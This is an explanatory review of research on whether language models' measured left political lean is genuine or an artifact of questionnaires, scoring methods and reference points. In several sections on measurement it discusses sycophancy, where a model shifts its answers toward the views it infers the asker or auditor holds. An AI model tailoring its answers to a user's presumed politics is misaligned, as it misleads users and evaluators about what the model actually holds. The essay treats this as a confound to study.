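# Whether political skew in language models persists across measurement methods

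## What would it mean for a model's left lean to be real?

Language models, the computer programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have given these systems political questionnaires, analysed the essays and policy advice they write, and asked members of the public to rate their answers. Most of this work places the output left of centre, which here means roughly more progressive on social questions and more supportive of redistribution and environmental regulation. Critics reply that the methods may share errors that would produce similar results even if the models had no lean.

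In this dispute, a left lean is a measured tendency of a model's output to fall left of a stated reference point, whatever the cause and whether or not it is a fault.

### How a text predictor gets a political score

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, they adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists libraries, websites, social media, news reports and speech transcripts among the sources of this text. The resulting model can continue any passage, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions.

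Post-training, the second stage, turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions. In a common version, hired annotators mark which outputs are good and which are bad, and further training makes outputs like the good ones more likely. Political content can enter at either stage. Stanford HAI points out that the model can absorb the opinions of annotators and of the companies that employ them. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes the lean mainly to post-training and argues that the goals of that training, harmlessness and honesty, themselves overlap with left-liberal values.

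Because a model has no voting record, researchers measure its political position in two steps. The first, elicitation, gets the model to produce something political, such as a forced choice, a free essay, a vote or a label for a news story. The second, scoring, turns that output into a position using an answer key, a word count, a second model or human readers.

The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, shows both steps. For the elicitation, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, had models reply to each statement with a single letter. They scored the four letters, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, as +2, +1, −1 and −2. They then flipped the sign wherever agreement was the left-wing answer, so that positive numbers always meant right, and took the mean. An instrument is a fixed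 set of political questions with a scoring rule of this kind.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined orientation tests with analyses of how closely a model's wording resembles that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, which viewpoints its policy recommendations contain, and how positively it writes about politicians on each side. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave models text from the official booklets for Swiss referendums and required a plain yes or no. Any of these designs can go wrong in how it elicits answers or in how it scores them. A prompt that demands one letter may produce an opinion that the model would never express unprompted, and a word count may treat an ordinary phrase as partisan because one party uses it more often.

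### Three claims under one word

People who call the lean "real" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

In the weakest sense, a left lean is real if the model's answers lean left under standard test conditions, with a bare question, the usual answer format and no information about the user. This is a *test lean*, and anyone can check it by running the test again.

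A *stable lean* is one that persists when the asker, the format and the task change. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested for part of this stability by keeping a model's answer to a policy statement only if it stayed consistent under repeated sampling, paraphrase, negation and a reversed order of the answer options. They also distinguished a political bias, which is a dependable preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which requires preferences to be ideologically consistent across policies. A model that dependably favoured both a carbon tax and longer prison sentences would have biases but not a left-wing worldview.

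A model can also have a *lean in use*, which shows up when ordinary people use it for their own purposes. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to fill in a 62-item questionnaire. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford's business school that slant is hard to gauge without a use case. A model might refuse every question on a political test, and so show no test lean, but still slant its summaries of the news. Another might lean left on every test but agree with whichever user it is talking to.

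Separating the three claims resolves some apparent contradictions. For example, Törnberg and Schimmel call the lean they measured under the default prompt "real" but deny that it is context-free. They accept that the lean exists on the test but doubt that it is stable.

Under these distinctions, an explanation counts against the lean only if it shows that the lean is an artifact of the measurement. Proof that annotators with left-of-centre tastes produced the lean would not show this, because the model's output would still fall left wherever the training takes effect. An artifact could arise if a model agrees with whatever statement it is given, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Such a model would get a left-wing score on a questionnaire where "agree" is nearly always the left-wing answer. If the wording of the items were reversed, the same model would get a right-wing score.

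Sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the asker seems to believe or want, is hard to classify. Models plausibly pick it up in post-training, where evaluators tend to reward agreement. But if a model gives left-leaning answers to a questionnaire because the prompt reads like the work of a left-leaning academic, the leftward direction comes from the model's inference about the asker. The model would then have a test lean but not a stable lean. Whether it also had a lean in use would depend on who its users were.

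### Left of what?

Every score also needs a reference point that counts as zero. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a political position too. If they are right, any reference point is a convention, and researchers should state which one they chose. Four reference points are in common use, and an invented example shows how far apart they can be.

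Suppose a model must choose from four ordered options for what should happen to the minimum wage, and it picks the second, "raise it a little". The table gives invented answers from American survey respondents of both parties and from members of another country's parliament.

| Option | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise it a lot | 60% | 10% | 45% |
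| 2. Raise it a little | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 3. Leave it alone | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| 4. Abolish it | 0% | 10% | 5% |

The test's designer sets its zero point by counting options 1 and 2 as left and options 3 and 4 as right. By that key, the model has given a left-wing answer.

Törnberg and Schimmel measure the model's distance from each party's respondents with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into another. To bring all the Democrats to option 2, the model's answer, 60% of them must move one step down and 10% one step up, which makes 0.7 steps per person. Among the Republicans, 50% must move one step and 10% two steps, which also makes 0.7. The model is equally close to both parties, so its answer is centrist by this measure.

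If the centre is the average position of a parliament's members, it is at 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.8. The model, at 2, is slightly to the right of it.

Whether an answer seems left-leaning depends partly on what the reader considers neutral. A reader who treats existing law as neutral will see an answer favoring a small rise as left-leaning, while the same answer looks like common ground to a reader who thinks all sensible people want that rise.

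Each of these zero points has a weakness. A test's zero depends on one designer's judgement of what is left and right, and Ceron and colleagues preferred to compare models with the answers that political parties had given to voting-advice questionnaires. A survey's zero comes from real people's answers, but opinion changes. The partisan benchmarks in Törnberg and Schimmel's study come from Pew Research panels of 2017 to 2021, while the models date from years later. Distance from Democrats and Republicans also doesn't measure a model's lean in countries without those parties.

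The centre of a parliament shifts with every election. Barmettler used the answers of 184 members of the Swiss National Council, of whom 58 belong to the SVP, the party furthest to the right. A bloc of that size moves the average to the right, which helps to explain how Barmettler could find models left of the parliamentary centre and yet nearest to two centrist parties. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models with parties' actual votes and then place both on a map taken from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate where parties stand. The centre then depends on expert judgement instead of seat numbers. When readers judge political slant, each uses their own idea of the centre, so a panel's result depends on who is on it.

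Two studies can therefore report opposite results about the same output without either having made a mistake. The lean is still not arbitrary, because a claim such as "left of the midpoint between the two parties' respondents" can be tested.

### The measurement model

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain measurement error using a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error. The average of many readings approaches the true height if the errors are as often too high as too low, but not if the ruler is biased. Their example of errors that don't average out is self-reported height on dating websites, where men and women both exaggerate. Collecting more profiles makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the exaggeration.

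Political scores need a few more terms. With positive numbers meaning left of the chosen reference point,

**score of model *m* by method *k* = L + d(m) + s + b(k) + e**

- L is the average lean of the models under study.
- d(m) is how far model *m* departs from that average.
- s is the error common to all the methods, the shared artifact.
- b(k) is the error peculiar to method *k*, including any effect of an unusual reference point.
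- e is noise, such as the variation between one run of a prompt and the next.

By convention, d(m) averages to zero across the models and b(k) averages to zero across the methods, so s includes whatever the methods have in common. Suppose L is 5, d(m) is 2, s is 3, b(k) is −2 and e is 1. The researcher sees only the total score, 9. Averaging over more runs shrinks e, and averaging over more methods shrinks b(k), so the result for this one model approaches L + d(m) + s, which is 10. Averaging over all the models also removes d(m), but the result then approaches L + s, which is 8, rather than L.

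Election polling has the same structure. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 American polls with the results of the 608 state-level elections they covered. Polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 percentage points on average, probably in part because different firms have trouble reaching the same people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. The researchers could measure this shared error because the votes were eventually counted, whereas there is no equivalent count to reveal a language model's true position.

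Where the line between L and s falls also depends on which sense of "real" is meant. If a model infers that the asker leans left and answers to suit them, those answers belong to L when the claim is about a test lean, because the output does fall left under test conditions, but to s when the claim is about a stable lean. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) made the general point that a response habit may spoil one psychological tester's results and yet be the trait another tester wants to measure.

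The equation assumes that s is the same for every model, but some models may be more sycophantic or more acquiescent than others. Those differences would look like differences in d(m).

Nobody can observe L directly, so researchers use indirect checks. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes several, three of which apply to political lean. *Convergent validity* is the degree to which different methods meant to measure the same thing give matching results. The paper's definition requires the comparison methods to have already been validated, which is hard to meet when every method is disputed. *Discriminant validity* is the degree to which measures of different things vary independently; a political score that rises and falls with a model's general readiness to say yes would fail this check. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which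 a score predicts behaviour outside the test, such as whether a model that scores left on a questionnaire also takes the left's side on an actual referendum.

Matching results can mislead when the methods are similar. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. The ratings mostly reflected the method. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, a different trait, but at only 0.13 with the word test's scores for courtesy, supposedly the same trait.

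### The two positions

One side holds that L is large. Rozado relies on the variety of the methods. Word choice, policy advice, sentiment and orientation tests have different weaknesses, so only an unusual error would push all of them left. Hagendorff concedes that many of the studies use poor methods and that some of their findings are unreliable, but holds that so many agreeing papers show the lean exists. On this view, b(k) and e vary in direction, so averaging the results leaves mostly L. This side can also name a mechanism, since post-training lets developers and annotators directly shape a model's opinions.

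The other side holds that s is large because the methods are less varied than they look. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, warns that a single run of a questionnaire mixes a model's dispositions with artifacts of the measurement. Törnberg and Schimmel name two influences on the result besides the model's own disposition: its accommodation to the inferred asker, and the balance of left-wing and right-wing items in the question set. The balance of items may differ from test to test, which would make it part of b(k). Accommodation to the asker is more likely to be part of s, since many different tests could lead the model to infer the same sort of person. Barmettler adds that earlier instruments all test politics in the abstract, so their agreement may not extend to concrete decisions.

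Neither side's position depends on L being zero or making up all of L + s. Törnberg and Schimmel say explicitly that their findings do not reduce the lean to an artifact, and Chatterjee, after averaging over 300 variations of the Political Compass Test, still places most of the models tested on the libertarian left. The two sides disagree about how much of L + s is L, and more studies using the same methods would only measure the sum more precisely.

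## What do political questionnaires find, and do they measure the same thing?

The first evidence that language models lean left came from questionnaires, which still supply much of the evidence. Agreement among them would tell us something about the models if they all measured the same thing, but if they mostly repeat one another, a long list of tests may amount to only a few independent ones.

### From a statement to a score

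In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." They introduced the task as a standardised political attitude survey for academic research, listed four codes from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and asked for one code with no explanation. A script entered each answer on the test's website, which returned an economic and a social coordinate after the last statement. Each coordinate is between −10 and 10, and negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. Strong disagreement that the rich are too highly taxed should move the economic coordinate to the left, but the test's owners don't publish how far.

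Other tests have more transparent scoring. *NewValues*, a modified version of the 8values quiz, compares the points a person's answers earn with the maximum possible and reports a percentage, with 50 as the centre.

Models don't always pick one of the permitted answers on a questionnaire. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, let them reply in their own words and had GPT-3.5 match each reply to a permitted answer. Rozado's own reading of 119 replies agreed with GPT-3.5's 93% of the time. But about a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated the question up to ten times when a reply was unusable, so the final score reflects answers GPT-4 gave under some pressure. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, instead estimate a model's tendency to refuse separately from its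 political leaning when it does answer. They conclude that off-the-shelf models often avoid taking sides rather than lean one way.

### What the early studies found

In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests within weeks of its release. Fourteen placed it left of centre, and the Nolan Test placed it in the middle.

At about the same time, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte put 630 statements to ChatGPT in three preregistered experiments, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is politically left-wing*. The statements came from the Political Compass Test and two voting-advice applications, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, which help voters find the party closest to their views. The researchers described ChatGPT's ideology as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. According to *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023),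 the result held when they changed the language, formality and order of the prompts.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists results from two other teams that gave GPT-3.5 the Political Compass Test. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the questions, repeated the test 100 times and got coordinates of about −4 and −4. Fujimoto and Takemoto repeated each question 20 times and got about −3 and −5. They kept the most frequent answer to each question and broke ties in favour of the most biased one, which can only push a score away from the centre.

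All of these scores depend on a zero point that a test's designer chose or on the positions of parties. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used the public as their reference point, comparing models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and these groups was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it remained when the researchers told a model to answer as a member of a given group. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The models also matched some groups, such as people over 65 and the widowed, badly for reasons that "left" doesn't capture.

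Rozado ran a much larger study in 2024, giving 11 tests to 24 conversational models ten times each, for a total of 2,640 completed questionnaires. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. The US edition of a party-matching quiz placed them closer to the Democrats and Greens than to the Republicans, and the British edition placed them closer to Labour and the Liberal Democrats than to the Conservatives. Scores changed little when a test was repeated, typically varying by about 7%.

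The Nolan Test was again the exception, as a comparison with the World's Smallest Political Quiz in the same study shows. Both report an economic and a personal score, with 50 as the centre. On the World's Smallest Political Quiz, the models averaged 33 for economics and 71 for personal issues, which put most of them in its progressive region. On the Nolan Test, their economic average was statistically indistinguishable from the centre and their personal average was only 57. The models and the names of the axes were the same, so the difference must come from the items or the scoring. In the measurement model, this is a large b(k), the error specific to one method.

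Rozado also checked whether the tests could produce results other than a left lean. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on right-leaning magazines and books and another on left-leaning ones, adding synthetic answers with the matching slant to each. The first copy scored on the right, the second on the left, and random answers near the centre. These results rule out an artifact that pushes every set of answers to the left, but not an error that affects ordinary assistants and that further training can override.

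### A smaller lean on an established survey

The Political Compass Test has no published record of how its designers developed its statements or tested them on people. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) criticize this, along with the test's use of loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as one about astrology. They compared the test with political items from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which social scientists have used for decades.

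Their design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier work. They gave 11 models 30 versions of each of 89 statements, three times each, and collected 88,110 answers. A third of the versions turned the statement into its political opposite. Almost all the prompts allowed a free reply, which a trained classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement, neutrality or irrelevance.

The score is the share of statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, calculated separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, scoring 0.5, and agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, scoring −0.3. Its overall lean is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would score 1 on both sets of statements and have an overall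 lean of zero, so a tendency to agree can't by itself produce a lean on this measure.

None of the 11 models was clearly right-wing, and those trained to follow instructions leaned left, but moderately. The most left-leaning models were about halfway to the corner of the chart, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass gave GPT-3.5 a stronger lean than the World Values Survey items did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of several other models. Faulborn and colleagues scored both sets of statements with the same formula, so the difference must come from the statements.

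The two sets also ranked the eleven models somewhat differently. The rank correlation was 0.71 on the economic dimension, which means that the sets disagreed about which model was further left in about 8 of the 55 possible pairs. On the cultural dimension, the correlation was 0.6, and they disagreed in about 11 pairs. This is fair agreement, but a study that used only one of the instruments could easily misidentify the most left-leaning model.

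### What base models show

A base model has had the first stage of training but not post-training. If base models were centrist, the political lean of finished models would have to come mainly from what developers do after that first stage.

The five base models in Rozado's 2024 study scored close to zero, and close to a fake model that chose its answers at random. The base models gave unusable replies 42% of the time, and when GPT-3.5 did assign an answer to a reply, Rozado agreed with it in only 56% of the cases checked. Rozado called the result inconclusive, since a test gives much the same score to a consistent moderate as to someone whose answers contradict one another. Faulborn and colleagues' base models also scored around zero, but Llama 2 7B leaned left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt said "please respond". In Rozado's later study, base models were centrist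 on three questionnaires but slightly left by the three other methods, perhaps because incoherent answers to the questionnaires hid a small lean.

Sakhawat and colleagues avoided incoherent answers from base models by using the models' probabilities instead of their written responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they recorded which permitted answer had the highest probability. They did this for two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-trained version.

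| Scale | Llama 3 8B, base → trained | Llama 3 70B, base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic (negative = left) | −0.62 → −0.99 | −0.49 → −4.24 |
| Political Compass, social (negative = libertarian) | −4.62 → −1.33 | −4.31 → −2.72 |
| 8Values, economic equality (above 50 = left) | 41.0 → 62.2 | 50.6 → 66.0 |
| SapplyValues, progressive (positive = progressive) | 0.00 → 2.19 | −3.12 → 2.81 |

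Instruction training moved both models to the left on economics and on the progressive scale, though by very different amounts. On the Political Compass's social axis, the base models were already libertarian, and training made them less so. The table therefore only partly supports the idea that post-training turns a neutral model into a libertarian-left one.

The method of reading the answers also affects the score. When the trained Llama 3 8B wrote out its answers in the main part of the same study, its Political Compass coordinates were −3.65 and −3.90. By the probability method, they were −0.99 and −1.33. Switching methods changed the economic score by more than two and a half points, while instruction training changed it by less than half a point.

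### Twenty-six models, three inventories

The main part of Sakhawat and colleagues' study covered 26 models available in late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model completed three questionnaires, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. SapplyValues has 46 statements and scores respondents on economic, authority and progressive axes. 8Values has 70 statements and scores them on economic, diplomatic, civil and societal axes.

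The Political Compass placed 25 of the 26 models in its libertarian-left quadrant. (That is 96.2%, but the paper's abstract gives 96.3%, which would be 26 of 27.) The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left but slightly authoritarian. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest from the centre, at −6.5 and −7.8, while Grok 4 was almost at the economic centre.

The 26 models averaged −3.69 and −4.32. Two years earlier, Rozado found averages of −3.69 and −4.19 with an older generation of models and a different prompt. The results could be this close because the lean is a stable feature of how companies build assistants, or because the test pushes assistants toward the same scores whatever their views.

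Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten different opening lines on seven models to see whether the wording of the request mattered. Differences between the models accounted for far more of the variation in scores than the opening lines did. But the lines were near-synonyms, such as a request for the model's opinion and a request for its view, and the rest of the prompt still described an academic survey, so the experiment tested little more than small changes in phrasing.

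### Do the scales agree with one another?

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations designed to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and correlate every score with every other. A correlation of 1 means that two scales rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Convergent validity requires scales for the same trait to correlate strongly even when they come from different questionnaires. Discriminant validity requires those correlations to be higher than the correlations between different traits, including traits measured by the same questionnaire.

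The table below compares the correlations that Sakhawat and colleagues highlight with those calculated from the mean scores they publish for all 26 models. A positive number means the two scales move together in the expected direction.

| Pair of scales | Reported | From the 26 models' means |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass economic and 8Values economic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Political Compass economic and SapplyValues economic | 0.91 | 0.53 |
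| Political Compass social and SapplyValues authority | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues progressive | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Political Compass social and 8Values liberty | – | 0.82 |
| SapplyValues authority and 8Values liberty | – | 0.08 |
| Political Compass economic and Political Compass social | – | 0.65 |

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the three inventories agree almost perfectly about economics. They also conclude that the Political Compass's social axis, which supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, tracks cultural progressivism and has nothing to do with attitudes to authority. The reported figures suggest that both conclusions are right.

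The p-values suggest a problem with the sample. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the two scales were unrelated. For a correlation of 0.92 across 26 models, it would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper reports about 5 × 10⁻²⁸, which is consistent with 70 observations after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. The experiment with opening lines had 70 questionnaires, with seven models each answering in ten versions. The abstract also gives a correlation of −0.64 for a pair of scales listed at 0.72 in the matrix. Reversing a scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its size, so the two numbers must come from different data.

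Ten questionnaires from one model under nearly identical prompts provide little more information than one. If the sample is really seven models, the p-value for the correlation of 0.92 rises to about 0.003, which is still good evidence of a relation. For the correlation of 0.72, it rises to about 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The correlation of 0.03 with the authority scale becomes almost uninformative, because the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.8.

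Grok 4.1 Fast accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation among the seven models on the economic axis. It scored 3.0, while the other six ranged from −2.5 to −6.3. Any two economic scales that both set Grok apart will correlate strongly, even if they rank the other six quite differently.

The means for the 26 models are a better guide. The economic scales still correlate, but more weakly, at 0.71 and 0.53 instead of above 0.9. The Political Compass's economic axis correlates more strongly with its own social axis (0.65) than with the SapplyValues economic axis (0.53), so Campbell and Fiske's second condition fails for this pair. The correlation between the two Political Compass axes may partly be genuine, since a model trained towards left-wing economic views may well also acquire libertarian social views. It may also be a method effect, as with the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy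 and honesty.

The full set of models also changes the conclusion about the authority axis. The Political Compass's social axis agrees well with the liberty axis of 8Values (0.82). SapplyValues' authority axis agrees with neither, perhaps partly because it hardly separates the models. All except Grok 4 score between −0.4 and 2.1. The statements on the SapplyValues axis probably matter too. Several concern the size and usefulness of government, such as whether society needs structure and bureaucracy. A model can endorse that and still reject state interference in people's sex lives, the subject of several Political Compass statements.

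The disagreement affects whether the models count as libertarian or authoritarian. The Political Compass puts 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian side of zero, but SapplyValues puts 21 of them slightly on the authoritarian side. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the F-scale, a test psychologists devised in 1950 to detect authoritarian attitudes. Most scored below the midpoint, which counts as non-authoritarian, but scores were higher in Mandarin than in English. The evidence that models are libertarian is thus much weaker than the evidence that they are economically left. All 26 models are left of zero on the Political Compass's economic axis, and 25 of the 26 are on each of the other two inventories.

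The correlations measure something different from the count of models left of zero. A correlation compares each model with the group average, so anything that shifts all the models equally drops out. In the measurement model, L and s disappear, and the correlation mainly reflects d(m), the differences between models. Even a perfect correlation between the economic scales would show only that they rank the models in the same order, and a shared artifact could still have placed every model left of zero.

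### How many separate tests are there?

Hagendorff argues from the number of papers that agree, but many of them use the same few tests, which somewhat weakens the argument. Hartmann, Motoki, Fujimoto, Rozado, Faulborn and Sakhawat and their colleagues all use the Political Compass. Almost all of the 11 tests in Rozado's 2024 study were among the 15 he gave ChatGPT in 2023.

The tests also share publishers. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* used 15 tests, six of them from one quiz website, IDRlabs. Two of those six were the English and Spanish versions of the Political Coordinates Test. Of the 11 tests in the later study, four came from IDRlabs and two were national editions of the iSideWith quiz. SapplyValues is a copy of an older quiz, the Sapply compass, with the interface of 8values, according to the notes to *Primo SapplyValues*, a later offshoot.

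About a dozen of the Political Compass's 62 statements also have a close counterpart in 8Values, SapplyValues or both, the other inventories that Sakhawat and colleagues used. The Political Compass and 8Values both include "All authority should be questioned," and both ask whether freer markets make freer people and whether each should contribute according to ability and receive according to need. The Political Compass and SapplyValues both ask whether land should be a commodity and whether a person can be moral without religion. All three ask whether charity is better than state welfare. A model will tend to answer matching statements the same way in different quizzes, which raises the correlation between the quizzes without adding information about the model.

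The evidence comes from about three families of questionnaires, grouped by who wrote the questions and why. The largest is online quizzes made to place people on a chart, which supply most of the numbers in this literature. The second is voting-advice applications, which ask about policies at issue in a particular election. Political parties answer the same statements, so the reference point doesn't depend on a quiz designer. Hartmann and colleagues used the German and Dutch applications, and Barmettler later used the Swiss one, Smartvote. The third is academic and professional survey research, which Santurkar and colleagues and Faulborn and colleagues drew on. It includes Pew's Political Typology Quiz, one of the tests Rozado used. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the quiz has only 16 questions and compares each result with the wider population.

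Studies in all three families have found left-leaning models, which is stronger evidence than agreement within the first family alone. But the families are not independent. Most of the studies ran in English, and most of the questions reflect Western political disputes. Nearly all of the studies also limited the model to a few permitted answers. Faulborn and colleagues mostly did not, but they still gave the model a ready-made political statement to judge.

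## Does the lean appear when models write freely?

If the essays, summaries and advice that people request from chatbots also lean left, the ready-made statements in questionnaires can't fully explain the lean. But free writing is difficult to measure, because researchers must decide how to word the requests and how to score thousands of texts for political position.

### Four methods in one study

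Rozado's 2025 study is the fullest single case for agreement between methods. It applied four methods to 20 conversational models, six base models, and two models given extra training to lean left and right, respectively: LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

Each model wrote policy recommendations for the United States and commentary on public figures. The recommendations covered 27 topics with 30 prompts each, for a total of 810. A typical prompt asked for ways the country could refine its policies on a topic such as housing. The commentary covered 290 figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists, with 15 prompts each, for a total of 4,350.

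The first method compares a model's wording with that of the US Congress. Rozado searched congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022 for pairs of adjacent words that one party uses far more than the other. He kept the 1,000 most Democratic pairs, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the 1,000 most Republican, such as "balanced budget" and "illegal immigrants". He then calculated how far the frequencies of these pairs in a model's text diverged from their frequencies in each party's speeches. He subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one, so a negative result means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

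For the second method, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it rated the sentiment of every comment on a public figure as negative, neutral or positive, and Rozado compared the averages for figures on the left and on the right. For the fourth, each model took three online quizzes ten times each, the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test.

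| Method | Material | Scoring | Conversational models | LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | Recommendations and comments | Word frequencies | All closer to Democrats | Strongly Democratic; slightly Republican |
| Policy labels | The same recommendations | GPT-4o mini | All mostly left-leaning | Each mostly on its own side |
| Sentiment | The same comments | GPT-4o mini | Warmer towards figures on the left | Each warmer towards its own side |
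| Quizzes | Answers to set questions | The quizzes' keys | Left of centre on average on both axes | Each on its own side |

All four methods place the conversational models on the left, and RightwingGPT's results show that each method can also produce a right-wing score.

The word-pair result for RightwingGPT is oddly weak. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be the more extreme of the two models, or that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". The second explanation would mean that the method scores every text too far left. For example, if the two models were really 6 points left and 6 points right of centre, the method might score them at 9 left and 3 right, and it would then score a neutral model at 3 left.

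Rozado checked the word-pair method against a million articles from 48 news outlets. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by AllSides, a media-rating organisation. This is good evidence that the method puts texts in roughly the right order from left to right, but a correlation can't establish that a score of zero marks the political centre.

The sentiment scores have a different weakness, because the gap between left and right depends partly on who is on the list and what they have done. Some prompts asked for the most important facts about a person, and an accurate account of a politician with a criminal conviction will probably be less positive than an account of one without.

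The methods also overlap, because the word counts use the same recommendations that GPT-4o mini labelled and the same comments whose sentiment it rated. Models asked for ways to refine a policy may propose new government programmes, which would tend to both add Democratic vocabulary and earn left-leaning labels. In the measurement model, this effect would be part of s, the shared artifact, for at least two of the four methods. Only the quizzes use separate material, so the study's evidence is closer to two independent lines, free writing and questionnaires, than to four.

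Rozado finally combined the four methods' results into one index by converting each set to z-scores, which measure how far a model is from the average model, and averaging them. Among conversational models, Google's Gemma 1.1 2b and xAI's Grok scored as the least left-leaning, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 as the most. Z-scores set the average model at zero, so the index can rank the models but can't show that they lean left as a group. The evidence for that comes from the separate results.

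### Writing requests from real users

Rozado wrote his own prompts, whereas *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) derived its prompts from 1.77 million opening messages that users had sent to chatbots. Filtering left 8,700 requests for help with writing about political matters. Annotators replaced the issue in each request with a blank and removed any slant, but kept the rest, including the spelling mistakes. For example, one user's request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue filled the blank.

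The researchers combined the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models available in late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, collecting five responses to each prompt. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded each response on a five-step scale from entirely for to entirely against the issue, with a separate category for refusals.

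A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts fell into the same category. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those stances were for or against rather than neutral.

Not all of these stances are partisan. Twenty-five of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and few people would want a balanced essay about them. The partisan result comes from 20 issues on which Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters. All eight models were much closer to Democratic than Republican opinion. The thousands of prompts give a very precise estimate of each model's stance on an issue, but 20 issues is a small sample, and a different 20 might give a larger or smaller gap.

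### A Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They translated 77 IssueBench templates for opinion pieces, speeches, social media captions and other texts into Swedish. They combined these with 107 policy proposals, 97 of them from voting-advice applications. Six models received a total of 148,302 prompts in neutral, positive and negative versions and returned 146,350 usable texts.

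Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text on a scale from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to 2 (only arguments for it). A model's position on a proposal was the average grade of the texts it wrote for the neutral prompts. Each party's position was −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the distance between a model and a party was the average gap between their positions over the 97 proposals.

All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology announced the result in a press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

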